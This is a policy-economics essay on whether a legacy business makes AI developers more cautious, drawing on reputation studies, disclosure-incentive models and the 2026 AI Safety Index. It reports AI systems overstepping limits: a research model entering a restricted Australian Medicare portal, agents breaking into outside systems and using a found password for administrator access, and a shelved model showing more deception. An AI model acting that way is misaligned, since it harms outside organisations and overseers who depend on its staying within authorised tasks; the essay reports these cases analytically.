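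Pollution and fraud differ in other ways too, so it helps to compare both kinds of victim in one study. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined 341 British enforcement announcements from 2001 to 2011. At that time, British regulators published nothing about a case until they had finished it and set the fine, and investors hardly ever sued, so the share price reacted to all the news at once. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fine, but only misconduct that hurt customers or investors caused them. When a firm had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to stop money laundering, its share price didn't react.

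Armour and colleagues also found smaller reputational losses at larger firms. This counts against the restraint view and is consistent with the smaller percentage losses that large companies suffered after AI failures.

### Why customers stay with a polluter

Suppose a paint company saves money by dumping waste in a river. Its paint is as good as before, and may be cheaper. A customer who switches brands has to find another paint and perhaps pay more for it, but one customer's switch doesn't make the river cleaner. If enough customers left, the company would stop dumping, but most of the benefit would go to people downstream. Customers therefore face a smaller version of the company's own problem, since protecting the river would burden them and mostly benefit strangers.

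A customer whom the company has cheated needs no concern for anyone else. She leaves because she doesn't want to be cheated again.

This difference affects how large a penalty courts and regulators must impose. If a failure does harm H and costs the company R in lost trade, they must add a penalty of H − R to make it bear the full cost. In the first invented example, a chatbot's failure did $400 million of damage and cost the integrated firm $300 million in trade, so the penalty would be $100 million. If all the victims were strangers and no customer left, it would be $400 million. Armour and colleagues likewise argued in a VoxEU column that financial firms should face much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties.

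Actual penalties don't follow any such rule. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) could explain very little of the variation in what polluters paid. It also found no significant relation between penalties and company size, so an integrated firm can't assume that a court will penalize it more heavily than a start-up for the same harm.

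### Sorting AI harms

The table applies Karpoff's test to six kinds of AI harm. Loss of control means an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

| Harm | Who suffers | Likely reaction of customers | Work left for the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or offensive answers | Users | Strong, if they notice | Little, except for hidden faults |
| Harm to a user's child | A customer's family | Strong, once it is public | Compensation, and dangers parents can't see |
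| False accusations against a non-user | A stranger | Weak | Most of it |
| Misuse against strangers | Strangers | None, or even approval | Nearly all of it |
| Hacking by an AI agent | Outside organisations | Some alarm among business clients | Most of it |
| Loss of control | Potentially everyone | Possibly nobody left to react | Nearly all of it, in advance |

The Gemini images belong in the top row because the people who complained could see the pictures. False accusations are harder to place. A chatbot that makes up a crime and attributes it to a real person also misinforms the user who asked, and users care about accuracy. But that user will seldom discover the mistake, and the person who does may never have been a customer.

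Reputation can be a weaker check on misuse than on pollution because misuse can attract customers. Some people choose an AI product because it will help them hurt someone. In late December 2025, users of Musk's chatbot Grok found that it would sexualise photographs of real people without their consent. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in eight days, including 23,000 of children. Grok's user base grew very quickly as word spread. According to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026), Musk at first laughed at the images and praised the growth in X's users. Some victims will have been X users, but the immediate commercial effect seems to have been positive.

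Hacking falls between the extremes. A bank that reads about a developer's agent breaking into someone else's computers may wonder whether to let the same agent into its own. The bank is then worried about the product it is buying, and Karpoff's argument implies that it will ask for safeguards or buy from another developer.

Reputation does least to deter companies from risking loss of control over an AI system. It deters by threatening future sales, so it depends on customers still being able to choose what to buy after the failure. Managers would fear for their own lives in a large enough disaster, but selling other products, such as office software, does not add to that fear. Customers can at most react to smaller warnings beforehand, if they hear of them.

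### A firm can lose only what it has

Even if every customer left, a firm couldn't lose more than its whole value. This is the judgment-proof problem again, with customers in place of courts. If early release would earn G, a firm worth V that cares only about money will accept any risk of failure up to

G / min(H, V)

and this assumes the failure would ruin it completely. Suppose that G is $1 billion and H is $16 trillion, the estimate of Covid's cost to the United States that Friedman mentions.

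| Who decides | Loss if the release fails | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $16 trillion | 1 in 16,000 |
| Integrated firm worth $4 trillion, ruined | $4 trillion | 1 in 4,000 |
| Specialised lab worth $1.5 trillion, ruined | $1.5 trillion | 1 in 1,500 |
| The same integrated firm, losing a tenth of its value | $0.4 trillion | 1 in 400 |

The legacy business gives an integrated firm more reason for caution than a standalone lab if a failure would ruin either company. But customers who can easily leave the firm's chatbot may keep using its search engine after a disaster, in which case the firm may accept more risk than the lab.

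The limit also removes any financial reason for a firm to keep a very large disaster from getting larger. If $8 trillion in harm would already bankrupt a firm, it would gain nothing from a safety measure that cut the harm from $16 trillion to $8 trillion, even though society would benefit greatly.

### Harm that stays inside the company

Customers can punish only the harms they hear about, and AI companies use unreleased models internally. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, twelve weeks later (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026)). Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports that the model opened non-public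 files, though the government said it had no evidence that they included anyone's personal information. Whether or not OpenAI was hiding the breach, customers could not have reacted to it during those twelve weeks.

A firm with more to lose has more reason to keep such an incident quiet. Suppose that disclosure would cost it R in lost trade. If it hides the incident, the news gets out anyway with probability q, and customers then punish it m times as hard for the cover-up. Hiding also carries expected legal costs of K. It pays to hide if

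R × (1 − qm) > K

Suppose a firm that hides a harm has a 30% chance of being discovered, discovery doubles the reputational punishment, and hiding adds $3 billion in legal costs. For the specialised lab in the earlier example, R is $5 billion. Hiding the harm saves it $2 billion in expected trade, which is less than the legal costs, so it discloses. For the integrated firm, R is $35 billion and hiding the harm saves $14 billion, so it keeps quiet. The reputational exposure that should make the integrated firm test its model more carefully also gives it a reason to conceal what went wrong.

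Neither company would hide anything if customers punished a cover-up more than 3.3 times as hard as an honest admission, since qm would then exceed 1. A large firm may also find secrets harder to keep because more people know them. The example therefore shows a temptation to hide harms, but how often integrated firms give in to it is unknown. Rules that require prompt reports of serious incidents and protect staff who make them would raise both q and K.

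### When everyone gets the blame

In the toy recalls, parents also stopped buying from companies that had recalled nothing. Akbar and colleagues cite a similar case from 2008, when the Chinese company SanLu sold milk powder contaminated with melamine and the scandal hurt the whole country's dairy exports. Something similar may be starting with AI agents. In November 2026, United Airlines said it would block customers from using them, citing cyber threats, The Record reported. Such a ban would take business from careful developers as well as careless ones.

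Suppose a failure makes customers distrust AI in general and destroys $100 billion of the industry's value. If the loss falls in proportion to market share, a developer with a quarter of the market loses $25 billion and its competitors lose the rest. A careful developer can also lose customers through someone else's mistake, so being careful protects it less than it would if customers blamed only the developer at fault.

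Large firms bear a little more of this loss than small ones, because they have a larger share of the market. Stakes in competitors have a similar effect. For example, because Google owns a stake in Anthropic, it would bear part of any damage that a Gemini failure did to Claude.

### Customers who object on others' behalf

Karpoff's argument assumes that customers mostly look after their own interests. Several recent studies of supermarket sales suggest that some customers also care about strangers. In *Do Consumers Care About ESG?*, Meier, Servaes and colleagues (2026) compared similar products sold in the same American counties between 2008 and 2019. Brand owners with an environmental and social rating one standard deviation higher had 10.6% higher sales over the next year. Sales also fell after bad environmental or social news but not before it, which makes it more likely that the news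 caused the drop. According to a Chicago Booth summary, Houston, Lin, Shan and Shen found that scandals cut sales by 5% to 10% for at least six months.

Other researchers found much less of an effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On Corporate Social Issues, U.S. Consumers Do Not Put Their Money* (2023) describes a study that found, in its broadest sample, no consistent change in what people bought after revelations of social misconduct. An effect appeared only among 76 revelations with unusually heavy press coverage. Meier and colleagues think the results differ partly because many companies in the other sample were small, private and foreign, and shoppers can't punish a manufacturer they can't connect with the product.

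The companies that make Gemini and ChatGPT are well known, so the larger estimates may be the better guide to AI. But it is harder for customers to leave Google's search engine or Microsoft's office programs than to switch brands of washing powder.

The clearest AI test came in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it feared they would be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI then took a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and users began a boycott called QuitGPT. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT from their phones at a rate 295% above normal (IBTimes UK, *ChatGPT Users Revolt*). Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*).

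Part of the shift lasted. Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to websites rose from 0.92% in January to 2.91% in March, and was still 2.66% in April, according to Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026). Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found a larger change among American app users. Claude's share rose from 1.5% to 13.1% between January and April, while ChatGPT's fell from 45.3% to 38.1%. Claude may have gained some of those users on its merits. ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide, according to a Sensor Tower count reported by The American Bazaar.

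In response, Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. So customers can punish a company for what it might do to other people, although some probably also feared being surveilled themselves. This was easy because they could delete one app and install another whose maker had publicly refused the same terms. They also distinguished between companies, which would be harder after a technical failure that any developer's model might have had.

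### Staff, governments and business clients

Employees might object to harm that customers ignore. In 2018, Google gave up Project Maven, its Pentagon drone contract, after staff protested. In late April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, a day after more than 580 employees had asked Pichai to refuse. Their letter argued for restraint on reputational grounds, warning of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business, and role in the world" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*), but it did not persuade Google's leaders.

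Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons. Layoffs have weakened tech workers' position, and Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists on which they once organised. Google could also point out that competitors had already accepted similar terms. Legal experts told Nolan that Google's contract seemed more permissive than OpenAI's, yet it attracted less criticism. Google is still not indifferent to such concerns, as it had left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms that February after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

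Microsoft's case better supports the idea that a firm will act on harm to strangers. In August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls a day. The people under surveillance weren't the customer. Microsoft's employees had been protesting for months about its work for the Israeli military, and some occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four of them, but it also brought in outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September it ended the unit's access to some of its services (Lawfare).

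Microsoft acted only after both the protests and the newspaper report, so it is hard to separate their effects. Its decision may not have hampered the surveillance much. The unit had moved the data within days of the report and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. A firm that drops a harmful client may repair its reputation without leaving the victims any better off.

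Investors may press for change too. *Incident Driven ESG Engagement* (2026) argues that public scandals are a main reason asset managers start questioning a company's directors. That pressure is weak at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders control the votes.

Governments are important customers, and firms can respond quickly to their anger. Australia's prime minister rebuked OpenAI on 24 September 2026 over the Medicare breach and the time it had taken to report it. Within five days, OpenAI had apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)). But a government can also punish caution. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. A firm that also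 sells cloud computing and office software to governments has more contracts at stake in such a dispute, so its legacy business may make it more willing to accept a powerful client's terms.

Public anger can also lead to lawsuits and regulation that reach the legacy business. This is probably the strongest reply to Karpoff, though it relies on the law rather than on customers. Companies often try to calm the anger cheaply. *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, by Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, classified 21,932 press releases and found that companies do more to improve their image after serious environmental or social violations, but typically in ways that don't help the people they harmed.

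Grok's image scandal followed the same course for most of a year. xAI promised to stop the images in January 2026 and became part of SpaceX in February. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting the deepfakes in June, so joining a company with rocket and satellite businesses to protect had not ended the problem. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX itself, along with X and the AI subsidiary. They allege that the companies deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users, and they want civil penalties and the return of any illegal profits. Harrison Dupré noted that Musk's companies, which had begun the year celebrating X's growth, responded with a long and much more serious statement about protecting children.

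## Whether integrated firms are more cautious than specialised labs today

Google was among the fastest developers in the autumn of 2026, although it should have been among the slower ones if a legacy business still restrained its owner. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

OpenAI spent most of those weeks without its planned flagship model. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November,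 two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Developers therefore no longer fully control when they release their best models.

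The best-documented delays of 2026 were thus at specialised labs, but outsiders seldom hear about delays. The public learned of Google's refusals to release Meena and LaMDA largely from former employees, and if Google is holding back a model now, outsiders might not hear about it for years. The number of releases is also a crude measure of risk. Four small models can be less dangerous than one large one, and in October Google let only selected users try Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model at the time.

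OpenAI also had a damaged reputation to protect. Four days before the Reuters report, Australia's prime minister had rebuked the company over the Medicare breach. Nobody has shown that the rebuke influenced OpenAI's decision, but a company whose agents are already in the news has more to fear from another failure. If the rebuke did influence the decision, reputation restrained a developer with no legacy business.

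### Safety reports

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and other developers promised governments to be open about how they manage the risks of their most capable models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It called the release experimental, as it had called Bard, and published a short report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise.

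Google was somewhere in the middle in how promptly it published safety reports, and the most and least punctual developers were all specialised labs. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't at the frontier. xAI, then still independent of SpaceX, released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. Anthropic published a long report on Claude Opus 4 the day it released the model in May.

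This measure has become less useful since January 2026, when a California law began requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. A company that publishes on time is now obeying the law, which is little evidence of how careful it would be without that law.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest outside comparison is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says it wants the Index to put "reputational pressure" on companies, so the Index is an attempt to use the mechanism that the restraint view relies on.

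For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey sent to each company, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The six areas contained 37 indicators in total, and the experts could decide how much weight to give each one. The overall score is the average of the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

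| Developer | Class | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Specialised lab | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Specialised lab | C+ | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Integrated firm | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Integrated firm | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | Specialised lab | D | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Integrated firm | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- |
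| xAI | Integrated firm since February 2026 | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Specialised lab | D | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | Specialised lab | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The five specialised labs average 1.32 and the four integrated firms 1.21, a very small difference. xAI was a specialised lab for most of the period the experts considered, and if it is counted as one, the integrated firms lead by 1.40 to 1.21. Because reclassifying one company reverses the order, the averages can't support either view.

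Among the five American developers, the two specialised labs take the top two places. But if company type were unrelated to score, this would still happen about one time in ten. Anthropic also accounts for much of the gap between the labs and the integrated firms. Google and OpenAI received the same grades for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, and Google was slightly behind OpenAI in the other three areas.

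The grades for current harms are probably the fairest test of the restraint view, since concern for reputation should do most to prevent harms that users can see. These grades cover how models perform on safety tests, how well companies protect privacy and how they respond to serious incidents. Google scored no better than OpenAI, and Meta scored considerably worse.

The Index has weaknesses that matter for this comparison. It covers mainly companies whose models rank near the top of a public leaderboard, so it leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, and would leave out any company so cautious that it had stopped releasing frontier models. Two of its indicators reward companies for answering the Future of Life Institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute also concedes that it often can't distinguish a company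 that does little about safety from one that discloses little. A specialised lab that sells itself on safety has more reason to publish what it does, so the scores may overstate Anthropic's safety efforts in particular.

### Who can stop a release, and who would

The reviewers criticised both integrated firms and specialised labs for weakening their promises to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged in some form to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. By summer 2026 all four had diluted or dropped those pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now planned to release new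 systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

This is what we would expect if both labs and integrated firms stand to lose by waiting. Both would lose almost nothing if everyone agreed to stop together. That is the only kind of pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support, and none of them has offered to stop first.

The Index also found it unclear whether anyone at Google can halt a release without senior executives' agreement. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety group. Google's senior executives are at least responsible for search as well as AI, but if nobody can overrule them, the company's caution depends on how they see the AI race at the time, as it did in December 2022.

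### More incidents or more disclosure

Known incidents at first seem to suggest that integrated firms are more cautious. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May and June. Anthropic disclosed in its listing documents that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain an administrator's access, change system settings and open someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

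On 4 December, Reuters reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both labs, possibly that month. No integrated firm was on the list. (The Commission had opened an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, shortly before the merger with SpaceX, but under a different law.)

How many incidents become public depends on how many happen, how many the company notices and how many it reports. Suppose a specialised lab and an integrated firm each have 40 incidents a year. If the lab notices three-quarters of them and publishes two-thirds of those, the public hears about 20. If the integrated firm notices half and publishes a tenth of those, the public hears about two. The lab would then appear ten times as dangerous as the integrated firm, even though they are equally risky.

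Some evidence suggests that this explains part of the difference. Both labs had disclosed the break-ins that led to the Commission's interest. The break-ins at Anthropic happened during tests, and a company that doesn't run such tests can't have that kind of incident. Meta and xAI scored far below the labs for both risk assessment and information sharing, so a short list of known incidents at either company is weak evidence that few occurred. The Index also criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging it, which is unlikely to encourage other staff to report problems.

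Google's lower incident count is harder to dismiss. Google received the same grades as OpenAI in both areas, so the Index contains no evidence that it is ten times worse at noticing or reporting incidents. However, only one of the ten indicators for information sharing covers whether companies report serious incidents. Google may have had fewer incidents, perhaps because it gives its agents less freedom, or it may have said less about them. The published record isn't enough to tell which, and OpenAI's twelve-week silence over Medicare shows that even a company with a long list of reported incidents doesn't report everything promptly.

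Other kinds of harm don't divide neatly between integrated firms and specialised labs. Families have sued both Google and OpenAI over suicides that they attribute to chatbots. One of the gravest incidents in the Index involves Anthropic, its highest scorer. The Future of Life Institute cites a reported link between the company's technology and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that caused mass civilian deaths. When asked about Anthropic's possible role in the strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, and that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

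If the Commission finds violations, its penalties could threaten a legacy business even though customers' reactions don't. European law lets it fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover, including turnover unrelated to AI. The maximum would be about $12 billion for Alphabet, based on its 2025 revenue, and about $2 billion for Anthropic, based on its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. The same breach could therefore cost Alphabet six times as much.

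### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta put its chatbots inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so a scandal would involve its existing business. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for the chatbots, which allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

Meta must have known about this danger, because more than 40 states had sued it in 2023 over alleged harm to young users, which later led to its $18 billion settlement. Reuters also reported that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously with AI companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. LeCun had said much the same about BlenderBot. People responsible for the whole company had considered the rules, and Zuckerberg, who had the most to lose from damage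 to Facebook, was by this account pushing for fewer restrictions.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks after the article, it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance or self-harm with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced that it would temporarily stop teenagers from using its AI characters. This fast reaction is consistent with the restraint view, under which firms respond quickly once customers know about a harm. But fear of exposure hadn't stopped the company from writing the rules, which might have stayed in force much longer if Reuters hadn't obtained the document.

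A year later, Meta was moving quickly again with Muse, its personal AI agent. Zuckerberg said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. If each account were used for ten tasks a day, a fault that occurred once in a million tasks would happen about 100 times a day. Meta used its existing audience to reach that size, which makes it hard to argue that its legacy business is holding its AI back. Rapid uptake doesn't mean Meta was careless, though, and no scandal about Muse on the scale of the one over the chatbot rules has followed so far.

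Meta's overall grade in the Index rose from D to D+ and its rank from sixth to fourth, partly because it published a more detailed safety framework. It also began paying outsiders to find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta, an integrated firm, was the only one of the eight companies graded in both editions to improve. Its improvement came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which had prompted several companies to publish fuller frameworks.

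### xAI before and after SpaceX

xAI is the nearest thing to an experiment, because its owner gained a large business outside AI almost overnight. It was a specialised lab, apart from the social network X, when Grok went wrong repeatedly in 2025. In May, the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised. The sexualised images followed at the end of the year, shortly before the February 2026 merger with SpaceX.

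The Index suggests that xAI, Grok's developer, did not become more careful after its merger, as it should have if a legacy business restrains its owner. In December 2025, xAI ranked fourth with a D. Fortune (2025) reported that the four companies below it also had a D or a D-, so the rank meant little. By June 2026, xAI had an F and ranked seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure for changing a release if a model crossed one of xAI's own danger thresholds. For the first time since the Index began, xAI also failed to answer the institute's survey, which went out in April, two months after the merger.

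xAI's grade could have fallen without its conduct getting worse. The summer edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and the serious-incident indicator would have counted against xAI even if nothing had changed since January. Declining to answer the survey would also tend to lower a company's score. DeepSeek fell from D to F over the same six months without a merger, so xAI's fall may have little to do with its own. The only conclusion that can be drawn with some confidence is that xAI showed no visible improvement in the first four months after the merger.

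Later events support the same conclusion. Musk's companies issued their serious statement about protecting children nine months after the merger, but within days of the November lawsuits against SpaceX.

This is weaker evidence against the restraint view than it may seem, because Elon Musk controlled xAI before the merger and controls SpaceX now, so the deal didn't put xAI under more cautious leadership. Starlink also doesn't share Grok's name, so the theory of shared names would predict little restraint anyway. The case mainly shows that owning another business isn't enough to make a firm cautious when a scandal is unlikely to spread to that business.

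### Too few companies to compare

Only about five American companies build frontier models that people use in large numbers, and they differ in many ways besides whether they own a legacy business. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. According to Anthropic's listing documents, its legal form requires it to weigh shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. If Anthropic bought a profitable, unrelated business, it would become an integrated firm, but there would be little reason to expect its safety work to change much.

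The integrated firms differ in their history, control and regulation. The Index grades Google DeepMind, whose British half was a research lab that Google bought in 2014. The lab's founders were already worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and Google's relatively good score may owe more to them than to its search advertising business. Meta and SpaceX each have one man who can overrule everyone else, and both men have publicly shown impatience with restrictions on chatbots. The reviewers thought that the ratings of Alibaba and Z.ai mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

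With five companies and at least four such differences, no statistical method could isolate the effect of a legacy business. Comparisons within one company avoid some of the problem, because the leaders and the mission stay the same. Microsoft, for example, released AI more slowly in Office than in Bing, and this still looks like better evidence for restraint than anything in the 2026 rankings.

### What the labs now have to lose

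The comparison is also becoming less meaningful, because specialised labs now have reputations and fortunes of their own. ChatGPT still has more users than Gemini. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that three American companies might list that year at more than $1 trillion each, which no company had ever done on an American exchange. Anthropic listed at more than $1 trillion in November.

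Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is more than six times the $20 billion liability in Trout's example, but it would not cover the worst outcomes. In the filing, Anthropic warns that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could pay, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

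Anthropic may be more sensitive to a loss of trust than Alphabet. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, it would make about $7.4 billion in profit on $67.2 billion in revenue over a year. If a failure cut its sales by a tenth and its costs stayed the same, it would lose $6.7 billion, or about 90% of that profit. Alphabet's operating margin was about 32% in 2025, so the same percentage fall in sales would cost it a little less than a third of its profit.

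The assumption that costs stay the same is too pessimistic, since serving fewer customers takes less computing power, but it is less so for Anthropic than for most companies. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion in commitments by Anthropic to buy computing, and Mills notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use fairly quickly. These commitments raise the cost of a scandal, but they also raise the cost of a delay, because Anthropic would owe the same payments while a finished model sat unused.

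A failure would hurt Anthropic mainly through its corporate customers. Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warned that failures by AI agents could damage businesses' trust in a company whose brand depends on safety. A customer who chose Claude because it seemed safer has a specific reason to leave if it proves not to be, whereas few people chose Google's search engine for its safety.

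The two companies' warnings to investors reflect this difference. Alphabet warns of harm to its brands in much the same terms it might use for any new technology. Anthropic's filing contains 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing documents, and the risks it covers include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also describes damage to Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business, and warns that the dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide.

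Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that its stance on safety could bring "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Pentagon's response to Anthropic's refusal had already given the company reason to expect this.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because such filings exist to tell investors what they could lose, so harm to other people is relevant only if it reduces the value of the shares.

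Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company in its filing and was playing down its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails, and it doesn't intend to slow the development of frontier models on its own. Anthropic concedes in the filing that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Alphabet also warns in its report that new technologies could draw people away from its products, so both companies have told investors that falling behind is as real a danger as a failure.
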